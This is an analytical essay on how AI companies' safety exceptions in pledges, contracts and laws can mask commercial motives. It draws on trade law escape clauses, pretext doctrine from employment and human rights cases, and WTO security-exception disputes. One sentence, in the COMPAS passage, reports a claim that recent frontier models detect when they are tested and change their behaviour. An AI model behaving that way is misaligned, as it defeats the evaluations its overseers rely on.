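# Safety exceptions in AI commitments: how they can hide commercial motives, and how to limit abuse

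## What a safety exception is and where AI rules contain one

A safety exception is a clause that releases a party from a rule or promise on grounds of safety or security. AI companies write such clauses into public pledges and customer contracts, and governments write them into statutes and treaties. Here is an invented one, in a form that a company might plausibly publish:

> The company will offer its models to all customers on equal terms, except where it considers a restriction necessary for safety or security.

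This commitment promises equal access up to the comma, then makes an exception for safety. Whoever uses the exception, whether a company or a government, is the invoker. Few people would want to delete it. A model that helps a bank find security holes in its own software will also help a thief find them, and a company that discovers the thief among its customers should be able to close the account. But the same wording also covers a refusal to serve a competitor, as long as the company gives safety as its reason.

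The models that matter most here are frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest level of general capability at their time. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, contains the voluntary commitments that sixteen companies accepted at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. It defines frontier models as those that can match or exceed the most advanced models. Last year's frontier model can therefore drop out of the category when more capable models appear, even if it hasn't changed.

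Developers usually run their frontier models on computers they control and sell access over the internet, so they can refuse some customers while serving others. They cannot do this with an open-weight model, because anyone can download its weights, the numerical parameters it learned in training, and run it on their own machines. A developer that wants to restrict such a model has to do so before releasing it.

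Distillation is the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and a developer can object to it on grounds of security or competition. The change log of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for handling catastrophic risks from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes distillation as a security concern. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* prohibit customers from using the service to build a competing product, which includes training a competing model.

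### The seven parts of an exception

Any exception has seven parts. A drafter who leaves one out has still settled it, usually in the invoker's favour. In the example clause they come out like this:

- The danger that triggers it is "safety or security", with no named hazard and no threshold of severity.
- The action it permits is "a restriction". A month's delay would qualify, and so would a permanent refusal, a higher price or a weaker version of the model.
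- The company itself decides. This makes it a self-judging clause, one whose wording leaves the invoker to decide whether the conditions hold.
- The standard of proof is that the company "considers" the restriction necessary. "Necessary" alone would invite the question whether something milder would do. After "considers", the company has only to hold the opinion.
- The clause has no time limit, so a restriction lasts until the company lifts it.
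- The company owes nobody notice. A customer may never learn that safety was the reason for a refusal, and other customers may never learn that there was one.
- There is no reviewer. A customer who doubts the reason can complain to the company, or look for some general law that happens to apply.

The last three parts are easy to miss because the drafter wrote nothing about them. A clause could define its danger precisely and still allow a restriction to run for years unannounced. A strict part can also partly make up for a loose one. A low standard of proof does less damage if the restriction expires after thirty days, or if an outsider sees the evidence soon after the event. It does the most damage in a clause like this one, where every other part is loose too.

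### Why drafters include exceptions

The best worked-out argument against removing the safety exception comes from the study of trade agreements. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Rosendorff and Milner (2001) asked why almost every such agreement has an escape clause, which lets a country suspend a concession without violating or ending the agreement.

In Rosendorff and Milner's model, two governments first bargain over the terms and then play a repeated Prisoners' Dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. In each round, an unforeseen shock changes the political pressure on each government to protect its own industry. If the agreement has no escape clause, a government under severe pressure cheats, its partner retaliates, and the whole agreement may collapse. With an escape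 clause, the government suspends the rule for a round, accepts a penalty and then resumes compliance. Rosendorff and Milner argue that the clause also makes agreements easier to reach, since neither side has to treat the initial terms as permanent.

The reasoning carries over to AI fairly well. A company that promises equal access today cannot foresee everything its models will be able to do in two years. If the promise has no exception, the company may have to choose between serving a customer it believes to be dangerous and breaking its word. A careful company will anticipate this and decline to promise anything.

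Anthropic's pledge to pause is an example of a strict promise that did not last, though the case is less clear-cut than it first appears. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the company's original policy promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive explained that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead".

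But Anthropic's pledge had always contained some form of exception. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) traces its wording through successive editions. The 2023 text allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with government. From October 2024, the company could lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic later rewrote the pledge even though it had already widened the exception.

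The author of a voluntary pledge can always amend it. Under the July 2026 edition of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect. This process is more orderly than silently breaking the pledge, but no outside party has to agree to the changes.

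### What an exception costs the people it binds

Rosendorff and Milner's argument for escape clauses requires that using one carry a penalty of the right size, and the example clause does not meet this condition. Governments abandon the agreement when a bad shock arrives if the penalty is too high, and they escape so often that the agreement enforces very little if it is too low. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the postwar treaty on trade barriers, a country that used the escape clause had to negotiate compensation with the exporters it hurt or face equivalent retaliation.

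The company in the example pays nothing to anyone. It may even profit, if the customer it turns away is also a competitor.

A second difference is that each government in the trade model tolerates the other's use of the escape clause because it may want to use the clause itself later, whereas an AI company's customers have no such clause. They can retaliate only by taking their business elsewhere, which is a weak threat when few companies sell a comparable model. The trade literature therefore gives good support for having an exception, but very little for letting a company use it without penalty.

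The party that invokes a safety exception usually also holds the evidence for it. In *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause*, Bagwell and Staiger (2004) model trade agreements on the assumption that governments know things about the pressures they face that their partners do not. An AI company probably has a greater information advantage, because it ran the tests, employs the people who understand the results, and can treat those results as trade secrets.

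Courts have faced a simple version of this problem. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes how the Wisconsin Supreme Court handled COMPAS, a proprietary program that estimates whether a defendant will offend again. The judges could not verify its method because it was a trade secret. They let sentencing courts keep using the program, but only with written warnings and not as the deciding factor. Any competent statistician with access to COMPAS could have assessed it. Rost doubts that access would be enough for frontier models, since recent ones can detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour.

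A company that gains from a restriction can still be right about the danger, but outsiders who cannot see the evidence have no good way to tell whether it is.

### Escaping a duty of openness and escaping a duty of safety

A safety exception lets a company escape a duty of openness or equal access in the name of safety, while a competition exception lets it escape a safety duty because of what its competitors are doing. Discussions of AI policy often confuse the two, although they work in nearly opposite directions. Anthropic limited access in the name of safety when it withheld its Mythos model, and again when a restriction on its Fable 5 model affected AI developers. The wording about other developers that it added in October 2024 was a competition exception.

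Competition exceptions are common. Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models. The argument for these exceptions is that strict safeguards take time and money, and may protect hardly anybody if an equally capable model with weak safeguards is already on the market.

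Williams and colleagues give several reasons to doubt this. A company can seldom measure a competitor's model accurately and may know little about its safeguards. Even with perfect information, the total risk stays the same only under particular conditions. Someone planning an attack may know of the famous model but not the one with weaker safeguards, or may use both together. Harms from bad health advice grow with the number of people who receive it. If every company may match the weakest safeguards in the field, the least careful developer sets the standard for all of them.

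The wording of these clauses varies a good deal. Under the framework that Williams and colleagues quote, OpenAI could lower its safeguards only after it had "rigorously" confirmed that another developer had released a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. It also had to judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions make the exception much tighter, on paper, than the invented one.

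Anthropic's current version is a duty that can lapse. If the company has a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends once the company no longer believes that it has "a significant lead", so the test is again the belief of the company invoking the exception.

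A single decision can involve both a safety exception and a competition exception. Suppose that Anthropic judges the risk from AI across the industry to be high and goes ahead partly because other developers' models pose similar dangers. Its policy then requires it to discuss those competitors' capabilities and safeguards in a published Risk Report. It may redact the report to protect public safety or trade secrets, but it must disclose that each redaction exists. Anthropic could therefore use a safety exception to withhold the evidence for a competition exception from the public.

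### Pledges, contracts and laws

AI rules with safety exceptions take three legal forms, and the form largely determines who can enforce the rule and who can question the exception.

The Seoul commitments are voluntary pledges, public promises that no law requires companies to make. Their signatories promised to be open about how they carry out their safety measures, except where openness "would increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information" out of proportion to the benefit to society. This exception covers both safety and commercial reasons, and a company that withholds something does not have to say which applies. It is also unclear whether the proportionality test limits both reasons or only the commercial one. If it limits only the commercial one, any increase in risk would justify silence. The signatories did agree that they should share the withheld detail with trusted bodies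 such as their home governments, though only "as appropriate". Rost compared six arrangements for overseeing AI and judged voluntary commitments by the leading laboratories to have the weakest institutional design.

A licence or terms of use is a contract that the customer accepts in order to get the service. In one version of OpenAI's *Business Terms*, the company may suspend a customer's access, or end the agreement, to head off a threat to security or any other "credible risk of harm or liability" to itself, its services or a third party. Four of the seven parts are reasonably clear:

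- The company acts on its own judgement.
- The risk has to be credible.
- The company will make reasonable efforts to notify the customer and give it a chance to fix the problem first.
- A customer who disagrees can take the dispute to binding arbitration.

The trigger is the weak point because either a threat to the public or a threat of legal liability for OpenAI satisfies it. The terms also set no limit on how long a suspension lasts. Anthropic's equivalent, as recorded by ConductAtlas, applies where the company "reasonably believes or determines" that there is a risk to its services or an attack on them. The word "reasonably" gives an arbitrator or judge a standard to apply, unlike "considers" in the invented clause.

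A law or regulation binds a company whether or not the company agrees to it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes California's Senate Bill 53, which requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A safety exception to a duty to publish naturally takes the form of a redaction rule, which lets the developer remove material before publication.

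A loose exception in a company's pledge can also become a model for legislators, and a regulator or court then has to decide what it means. GovAI notes that the companies' voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Governments also write exceptions for their own use. In addition to its ordinary escape clause, GATT has a national security exception that lets a government release itself from promises it made to other governments.

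## What makes a stated safety reason a pretext

A stated reason for a decision is a pretext if it did not drive the decision, whether or not the reason is true. If a company cuts off a competitor to protect its own sales and cites a security flaw, the reason is a pretext even if the flaw exists. A company that acts because it believes there is a danger, and says so, has not used a pretext even if it turns out to be wrong.

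To see how pretext differs from similar cases, suppose that Alder develops a frontier model and sells access to it. Birch, a customer, has built a coding assistant on that model, and it competes with Alder's own. One week, Birch's account sends forty requests for malicious code, and Alder suspends the account, citing security.

### Four neighbours of pretext

Suppose Alder's security team wanted the account closed because of the forty requests, its head of sales wanted it closed because Birch was winning customers, and the chief executive was persuaded by both. Alder had mixed motives, and its stated reason is true but incomplete. The case is hardest when neither reason would have been enough alone. Perhaps Alder normally just warns a customer who makes forty such requests, and would never have suspended one just for selling well.

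A mistaken safety reason is not a pretext if the company believes it. Suppose Alder's detection software miscounted, and nearly all of the requests were harmless exercises from a security course. If Alder believed the count and acted on it, its reason was wrong but genuine. That reason becomes a pretext if Alder's engineers find the fault a week later and the company keeps the suspension anyway because sales have picked up.

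A belief can also be both self-serving and sincere. Alder's chief executive has read every alarming report about Birch closely, skimmed the reassuring ones, and now sincerely believes Birch is dangerous. The stated safety reason isn't a pretext here either, because the chief executive acted on that belief, even though commercial interest shaped it. It comes close to being a pretext if the chief executive suspects that a simple test would clear Birch and decides not to order it.

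Finally, a company may exaggerate a danger as marketing. Alder tells investors that its next model is frighteningly powerful, then releases it on schedule. The claim may be misleading, but it isn't a pretext, because Alder isn't using it to justify a restriction. If Alder cites safety to hold the model back for two weeks, but does so only because a delay makes the announcement more convincing, the safety reason is a pretext.

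### How courts judge mixed motives

The rules below come from employment law, constitutional law and human rights law, where judges have spent decades deciding whether a stated reason is a pretext. No court has to apply these rules to Alder and Birch.

Verstein (2018), in *The Jurisprudence of Mixed Motives*, surveyed how American law treats people who act for a proper and an improper reason at once. He found that more than a thousand standards could be defined, but that courts commonly use only four. To compare the standards, he gave each motive a strength, where 1 is just enough to produce the action by itself. The numbers show where the standards give different results, though they don't measure anyone's actual motives.

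Two of the four standards each treat all mixed-motive cases the same way. Under a sole-motive standard, Alder loses only if it had no proper motive, so it wins if it had any real concern about security. Under an any-motive standard, it loses if it had even a slight commercial motive.

Under the but-for test, a court asks whether the decision would have been the same without the improper reason. In *Mt. Healthy v. Doyle* (1977), a school board had let a teacher go, partly for speaking out and partly for making obscene gestures at students. The U.S. Supreme Court held that once the teacher had shown that protected speech was a motivating factor, the board had to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it would have made the same decision anyway. Alder passes this test if its records show that it suspends every account with more than twenty-five such requests. Verstein (2018), in *The Failure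 of Mixed Motives Jurisprudence*, observed that courts increasingly use the test.

The European Court of Human Rights chose a different test in *Merabishvili v. Georgia* (2017). The European Convention on Human Rights lets governments restrict some rights for listed purposes, and its Article 18 forbids using those restrictions for any other purpose. The judges held that a government breaches Article 18 when its improper purpose is predominant and the permitted one is "simply a cover", but not merely because an improper purpose is also present. To decide which purpose predominates, they consider all the circumstances, including how reprehensible the hidden purpose is, and not just which purpose was stronger.

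The but-for and predominant-purpose tests can give opposite answers, as these four versions of Alder's decision show. The motive strengths are illustrative. The last column uses Verstein's simpler form of the predominant-purpose test, in which the stronger motive decides.

| Alder's motives | Safety | Commercial | But-for test | Predominant purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety enough alone, commerce slight | 1.4 | 0.2 | Alder wins | Alder wins |
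| Either enough alone, commerce stronger | 1.2 | 1.6 | Alder wins | Alder loses |
| Neither enough alone, safety stronger | 0.7 | 0.5 | Alder loses | Alder wins |
| Commerce enough alone, safety slight | 0.2 | 1.4 | Alder loses | Alder loses |

For a one-off restriction, the but-for test seems the better choice. Applying it means working out what the company would have done to a customer that was not a competitor, and past decisions can help show that. The test also keeps in place restrictions that a company concerned only with safety would have imposed. Its drawback is that Alder's stated reason in the second row would not count as a pretext, although Alder cared more about its sales than about safety.

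The European judgment is more useful for restrictions that last. Georgia had detained Merabishvili, a politician from the previous governing party, while it investigated him for criminal offences. Nearly seven months later, officials secretly took him from his cell at night to the chief prosecutor, who wanted information about a death and about a former president's bank accounts. The judges found that the detention began for a proper purpose, but that getting this information later became its main purpose. A restriction's main purpose must stay permissible for as long as the restriction lasts. By that standard, Alder's suspension of Birch could begin lawfully and later become an abuse, even if Alder announced nothing new.

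### Getting the real reason into the open

Both tests assume that a court can find out what moved the decision-maker. The U.S. Supreme Court's *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973) set out an order of proof for doing so. Green, a black mechanic and civil rights activist, had lost his job at an aircraft manufacturer in a general layoff. He joined a protest that blocked the roads to the plant with stalled cars, and the company later refused to rehire him, citing the protest. The court laid down three steps:

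1. The applicant shows that he belongs to a racial minority, that he applied and was qualified, that the employer rejected him, and that it went on looking for people with his qualifications.
2. The employer states a legitimate reason for the rejection.
3. The applicant gets a fair chance to show that the stated reason is a pretext.

Green had met the first requirement and the company had met the second, so the justices sent the case back to the lower court to consider the third. They did not find that the company had discriminated.

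Under this method, Birch would first show that it competes with Alder, that it met the published terms of service, and that Alder suspended it while still serving similar customers. Alder would reply by citing the forty requests. Birch could then point to another customer that had just as many malicious requests and no competing product but received only a warning.

The second step is easy, since Alder only has to state a reason, but it commits Alder to one explanation that Birch can then test. The method works less well when motives are mixed. The security reason may be true, so Birch can't show that it is false, even though the suspension would never have happened without the lost sales. Some American judges want to revisit the whole framework. According to Employment Law Worldview's *Rethinking Summary Judgment in Employment Discrimination Litigation* (2026), the Supreme Court declined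 a request to do so in January 2026, and lower courts still disagree about whether they need the framework.

### "The company gains, so the safety reason is false"

People who distrust a safety restriction often begin with who profits from it. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. The restriction brings the company a commercial gain.
2. The company knew that it would.
3. A company that knows a decision will bring a gain makes the decision for the sake of that gain.
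4. If a company makes a decision for the sake of gain, safety did not drive it.
5. So safety did not drive the decision, and the danger is not real.

The first two premises are often true, but the third is not, because people foresee many benefits that they don't act for. Verstein treats a motive as a reason that the person believes is guiding the action. When Alder closes the account of a thief who has been using its model to break into banks, it also avoids a lawsuit. Alder knows this, but would probably close the account even without that benefit.

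The fourth premise leaves out mixed motives. The European judges rejected this premise for governments. They distinguished officials who mainly pursue a permitted purpose and also want "some other advantage" from officials who use that purpose as a cover. The second half of the conclusion does not follow even if every premise is true, because a selfish company can still be right about the danger.

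In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, described how sincere and selfish groups can support the same rule. Baptists lobbied for laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers supported these laws because their legal competitors had to close. Regulators were content too, because the laws were easy to administer.

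The bootleggers' profits don't show that the Baptists were insincere or that alcohol was harmless. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle described a similar case in the American timber trade. Limits on logging to protect the northern spotted owl covered 320,000 acres belonging to Weyerhaeuser, a timber company, but they also closed more than five million acres of federal forest to loggers. Lumber prices soared, and Weyerhaeuser's quarterly earnings rose 81 per cent from a year earlier. Those earnings are not evidence of how much forest the owl needs.

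Yandle's groups were separate organisations lobbying a legislature. In an AI company, the Baptist may be the head of safety and the bootlegger the head of sales, and the same chief executive listens to both. His theory is still useful there because he paid attention to the details of rules. Bootleggers would not have supported a ban on drinking on Sundays, since they wanted to limit competition, not consumption. A safety restriction is therefore suspect when its terms suit a commercial aim better than the safety aim. If Alder blocks malicious code for everyone, the rule suits its stated purpose, but a rule that bars only customers with competing coding assistants, and leaves equally risky customers alone, suits the sales department much better.

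Yandle also remarked that bootleggers and Baptists seem to be everywhere once someone has explained the theory. He meant this as a point in the theory's favour, but if nearly every successful rule enriches somebody, finding the person a rule enriches is weak evidence that its stated purpose is false.

### "They sincerely believe it"

A stated safety reason is not a pretext if the people who imposed the restriction honestly believed the danger was real and acted because of that belief. Defenders of a restriction sometimes treat this sincerity as enough to justify it, but the belief doesn't establish that the danger exists or that the restriction is a sensible response to it.

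People can also treat others unfairly while sincerely believing the reason they give. Verstein excludes unconscious bias from his account of motive, but mentions a boss who sincerely fires an employee for poor work that he noticed only because of an unconscious reaction to the employee's race. Similarly, Alder's security staff could read the logs of Birch, a competitor, every day and everyone else's once a month. They would find more misuse at Birch and sincerely conclude that Birch was worse. Under *McDonnell Douglas*, an employer could refuse to rehire people who had taken part in unlawful protests against it, but only if it applied that standard equally to all races.

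It is also unclear whose sincerity counts, because people in the same company can have different motives. A safety researcher may write an honest memo that an executive then uses for commercial reasons. The European Court of Human Rights once presumed that governments acted in good faith and looked for proof of bad faith. It now assesses objectively whether there was an ulterior purpose, according to its guide to Article 18, updated in February 2026.

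### What counts as evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, explains why a company's statement about its own motives is worth so little. It is easiest to use with odds:

> odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the reason is genuine ÷ chance of the evidence if it is a pretext)

The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose Alder's safety reason is equally likely to be genuine or a pretext. Suppose also that companies with a genuine reason publicly cite safety in 95 per cent of cases, and companies with a pretext do so in 80 per cent. Alder is then about 1.19 times (95 ÷ 80) as likely to cite safety if its reason is genuine, so its statement raises the probability that the reason is genuine from 50 per cent to only about 54. The increase is small because both kinds of company usually cite safety.

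Suppose Alder also stops using the model for the risky task. Suppose too that 60 per cent of companies with a genuine reason would do this, but only 10 per cent of those with a pretext, because they would lose the advantage they were after. The ratio is 6. Multiplying 1.19 by 6 gives odds of about 7.1 to 1, or a probability of about 88 per cent that Alder's reason is genuine. Without the public statement, stopping would have raised the probability from 50 per cent to about 86 per cent.

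A company's failure to give something up is also evidence. If Alder cites safety but keeps using the model itself, the ratio for its continued use is 40 ÷ 90, and the probability that its reason is genuine falls to about 35 per cent. Commercial gain is weaker evidence. If 70 per cent of genuine restrictions and 90 per cent of pretextual ones benefit the company, learning that Alder benefits lowers the probability from 50 per cent to 44, which is a reason to look further but far from proof of a pretext.

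This calculation makes two simplifications. It treats every reason as either genuine or a pretext, which ignores mixed motives. It also multiplies the ratios, which is valid only if the statement and the costly act are independent once we know whether the reason is genuine. The result also depends a good deal on the starting probability. Someone who began at 20 per cent would end at about 64 per cent after the same evidence.

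A good sign is therefore one that is much more likely under one explanation than under the other. Five are worth looking for.

The example relies on the invoker giving something up. This evidence weakens as companies learn which gestures impress people, because a company can give up a use of the model that it never valued. If companies using a pretext begin doing this in 30 per cent of cases instead of 10, the final probability that the safety reason is genuine drops from 88 per cent to about 70. An outsider therefore has to ask how much the company lost by giving up that use.

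Timing helps when there are two possible triggers. A suspension the day after the forty requests suggests a security reason, while one three months later, the day after Birch won Alder's biggest customer, suggests a commercial one. But suspicious timing rarely settles a case. In *Merabishvili*, the judges thought it understandable that the timing and political context had raised suspicions, but they did not find that the detention was chiefly meant to remove Merabishvili from politics. One reason was that Georgian courts had not detained all of his colleagues. Of thirty-five former officials facing charges, fourteen were in detention and fourteen were on bail.

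How the same party treated similar cases is often the most useful sign of pretext available to an outsider. In *McDonnell Douglas*, the justices called it "especially relevant" whether the company had kept or rehired white employees who had done something comparably serious. Similar comparisons mattered in *Australia – Salmon*, a trade dispute over an import ban. But the cases have to be closely alike. A customer that sent forty requests for malicious code is a poor match for a customer that sent two. Where no single case matches, a pattern across several cases may help. The European judges give weight to repeated measures against the same person or group. The American justices allowed statistics about an employer's general practice but warned that these may not decide an individual case.

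Changing the stated reason counts against the company invoking the exception, because a company that acted for a reason had that reason at the time. If Alder first cites malicious code, then unpaid bills, then data protection, it probably came up with at least two of those explanations after it acted. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected an official explanation because it did not match the record of how the decision was made. Adding detail to the original reason is different, since an engineer who reports "suspicious traffic" on Monday and "forty requests for malware" on Thursday has only learned more about the same problem.

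Internal records come closest to direct evidence, especially those written before anyone expected a dispute. A message from Alder's head of sales asking for "a security reason" to drop Birch would be stronger evidence than all the other signs together. But Alder holds the messages, and a company that expects a challenge can fill its files with memos that support its stated reason. Missing records can also be evidence. Georgia's government said its prison cameras had automatically erased their footage after twenty-four hours, but a deputy minister who had overseen the system said it kept footage for a month. The judges counted this against the government when they accepted Merabishvili's account of the night-time meeting. They did not insist on direct proof and were willing to draw inferences from a government's conduct, especially where it alone held the information.

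### When nobody can prove the motive

Often the evidence doesn't settle whether a stated reason is a pretext, and someone still has to decide whether the restriction should stand. The practice of the European Court of Human Rights suggests a way to decide. Reviewing its own case law in *Merabishvili*, the court observed that governments usually have little trouble persuading it that a restriction had a legitimate aim, even when the applicant argues convincingly for a hidden one. The court looks more closely at whether the restriction was necessary and proportionate to that aim.

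American employment law has a rule that goes further, because it doesn't require proof of the employer's motive. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that a practice that in effect excludes black applicants is unlawful if the employer cannot show that it relates to job performance.

In the case of Alder and Birch, a reviewer could ask how dangerous the requests were, whether filtering them would have been enough, and whether other customers with similar records kept their access. The suspension should stay only if filtering would not have dealt with the danger, regardless of whether Alder was sincere or benefits commercially. These questions are hard, but they are about computers and customers rather than motives, so an outside expert can investigate them.

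There are good reasons not to disregard motive entirely. Verstein argues that courts can handle mixed motives much more easily than they suppose. *Merabishvili* established that a restriction can satisfy the ordinary rules and still be an abuse if its chief purpose was improper. Motive also helps predict what the invoker will do next. If the danger was real but Alder acted mainly to protect its sales, a reviewer would leave Birch suspended for now. Once Birch had cleaned up its account, the reviewer would have good reason to check that Alder let it back in.

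## Who decides whether the exception applies: the security clause in trade law

A reviewer's questions for Alder are useful only if someone has the power to ask them, and a party that calls its decision a matter of security often denies that anyone does. Governments have argued about this since 1947, when they wrote GATT's security exception, Article XXI. Like the invented clause, Article XXI depends on what the party invoking it "considers" necessary.

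### The clause and the fears of its drafters

Weiler, Arato and colleagues (2025), in *International Trade Law Through the Cases*, reprint the text. Paragraph (b) lets a country take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", and lists three circumstances:

- The action relates to nuclear materials.
- It relates to the arms trade, or to trade in other goods that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment.
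- The country takes it "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

Paragraph (a) lets a country withhold any information whose disclosure it considers contrary to its essential security interests. A government can therefore invoke the exception and withhold the evidence that it applies.

Most of the argument since then has been about whether the words "which it considers" apply only to "necessary" or also to the list. Under the first reading, an outsider may check whether there really is a war or an emergency, while under the second, the party invoking the exception decides that as well as what is necessary.

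The drafters saw that countries might abuse the security exception. In July 1947 the Dutch delegate suggested that "essential security interests" might be "a very big loophole", according to the *Integrated Executive Summary of the United States of America* (2021), a summary of legal arguments from the Office of the US Trade Representative. The American delegate, whose government had proposed the text, answered that the exception had to leave room for real security measures without letting countries adopt, "under the guise of security", measures "which really have a commercial purpose". The chairman thought that only the atmosphere among the members would prevent abuse.

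In 1975, Sweden stretched the clause to justify quotas on imported leather shoes, plastic shoes and rubber boots. It argued that domestic production had fallen so low that the country might be unable to supply itself in a war (Alexander, 2023, *The 2022 U.S. Steel/Aluminum Tariff Ruling*). Other members replied that Sweden had given no detailed economic justification and had acted at a time of high unemployment. Sweden eventually withdrew the quotas under political pressure.

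The Swedish argument wasn't absurd, since armies need to be "well soled", as Knoll remarked in *The Impact of Security Concerns upon International Economic Law*. But Sweden was at peace and preparing for an emergency rather than acting during one. The third circumstance does not obviously cover such preparation, and no panel ever ruled on the point.

For the next four decades, governments mostly took whichever view of the clause suited them. In 1982 the European Economic Community banned Argentine imports during the Falklands war and told the other members that such a measure needed no notification, justification or approval. By 2019, however, the European Union was arguing that outsiders could review these measures. When the United States embargoed trade with Nicaragua in 1985, it agreed to a GATT panel only on the condition that the panel not examine its security claim or motives.

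### How the panel reasoned in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*

The World Trade Organization (WTO) took over GATT in 1995 and hears disputes through panels, usually of three people. No panel interpreted Article XXI until *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019). Relations between Russia and Ukraine had collapsed in 2014, the year Russia annexed Crimea. From January 2016, Russia made Ukrainian lorries and trains bound for Kazakhstan, and later Kyrgyzstan, detour through Belarus. From July, it banned some goods from crossing without special permission.

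Russia did not defend these restrictions on their merits. It argued that it alone could judge them, and that the panel should simply record that Russia had invoked the exception. The extracts in Weiler and colleagues show the panel working through five questions instead:

1. **Did one of the listed circumstances exist?** The panel decided this for itself, because a list that the invoker could interpret as it liked would limit nothing. It defined an emergency in international relations as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Ordinary political and economic quarrels do not qualify. Here the UN General Assembly had recognised an armed conflict, and that was evidence enough.
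2. **Did Russia act during the emergency?** This is a matter of dates, and the panel checked them.
3. **Had Russia stated a genuine security interest?** Each country may define its own interests, but it must do so in good faith and cannot relabel a trade interest as a security one. The further the emergency is from war, the more precisely the country must explain itself. Russia had only put a "hypothetical question" about unrest, refugees and a neighbour's loss of control over its border. With a conflict so close to war, the panel found this "minimally satisfactory".
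4. **Could the restrictions plausibly protect that interest?** The panel asked whether they were so remote from the emergency, or so unrelated to it, that nobody could believe Russia had adopted them for security. They were not.
5. **Were the restrictions necessary?** The panel left this entirely to Russia, since otherwise the words "which it considers" would have no effect.

Russia won the case, but the panel rejected the argument that mattered to other governments, holding that invoking Article XXI is not "an incantation that shields a challenged measure from all scrutiny". Good-faith review is a light check that the government invoking the exception has stated the security interest it is protecting and that the measure is a plausible response.

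The panel's check was very light. The United States and Ukraine, Russia's opponent in the dispute, both complained that the panel had made Russia's case for it. *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2020), a case note in the American Journal of International Law, describes a compromise in which the panel closed a major loophole by insisting on review but respected Russia's sovereignty by setting a low threshold. The note also points to a remaining loophole. Armies use so many goods that a broad reading of the words about supplying a military establishment could excuse restrictions on boots and almost anything else.

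### What the plausibility test missed

Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen (2021), in *Separating the Political from the Economic*, examined which goods Russia had stopped, which the panel had not done. One of the bans covered goods on which the Eurasian Economic Union, a customs union that includes Russia and Kazakhstan, charged import duty. It therefore applied to railway passenger coaches with a top speed of between 140 and 250 kilometres an hour, which carried a 10 per cent duty, but not to coaches that could reach 250, which were duty-free. It is hard to see how a threat to Russia's security could explain this difference.

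The restrictions also seem to have hurt Ukraine's trade. In 2016 its exports to Kazakhstan fell by 44 per cent, from $713 million to $400 million, and those to Kyrgyzstan by 47 per cent. The next year Ukrainian exports began to recover elsewhere, even to Russia, but not to these two countries. Exports had been falling since 2014, though, so the restrictions cannot account for the whole decline, and even a large effect is little evidence of Russia's motive.

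In what they call a preliminary analysis, Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen conclude that the choice of goods suggests economic and geopolitical aims. This choice is stronger evidence against the security reason than for any particular commercial one. They describe the customs revenue at stake as negligible for Russia. Most of Ukraine's main exports on the route were dutiable, so the ban may just have been a convenient way to punish Ukraine for turning towards the European Union. They leave open whether weakening an enemy's economy can itself count as protecting national security, in which case even the rule about trains would have some security purpose.

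One of Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen's arguments is less convincing. They say that a genuine threat would have called for a ban on all goods from Ukraine, or on goods selected by security criteria. A test that favoured total bans would reward governments for restricting more than they need to. The second half of the argument is stronger, because the line between banned and permitted goods followed the customs tariff and not the danger. Yandle's account of bootleggers and Baptists suggests checking this kind of detail, but the panel did not. Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen accept that, as a matter of law, the panel's restraint fits the design of Article XXI.

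### A restriction that failed

A government can fail the plausibility test, as Saudi Arabia did in *Saudi Arabia – Intellectual Property Rights* (2020). The WTO's intellectual property agreement has a security exception with the same wording as GATT's. In June 2017 Saudi Arabia cut all ties with Qatar, which it accused of supporting terrorism. A pirate service called beoutQ then began broadcasting content owned by beIN, a Qatari sports and entertainment company. Saudi measures kept beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers to sue, and the authorities did not prosecute the pirates. Qatar argued that Saudi Arabia's real aim was to build up its own media industry.

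The panel used the same method as in the Russian case. It accepted that there was an emergency and that Saudi Arabia had stated its interest clearly enough as protection from "terrorism and extremism". It also accepted that keeping Saudi lawyers away from beIN was plausible as a security measure, because Saudi Arabia was trying to end all contact between its people and Qataris. But it found no plausible security reason for leaving beoutQ alone, since prosecuting the pirates would not have required anyone in Saudi Arabia to deal with a Qatari, and the piracy also harmed outsiders such as UEFA and the Premier League.

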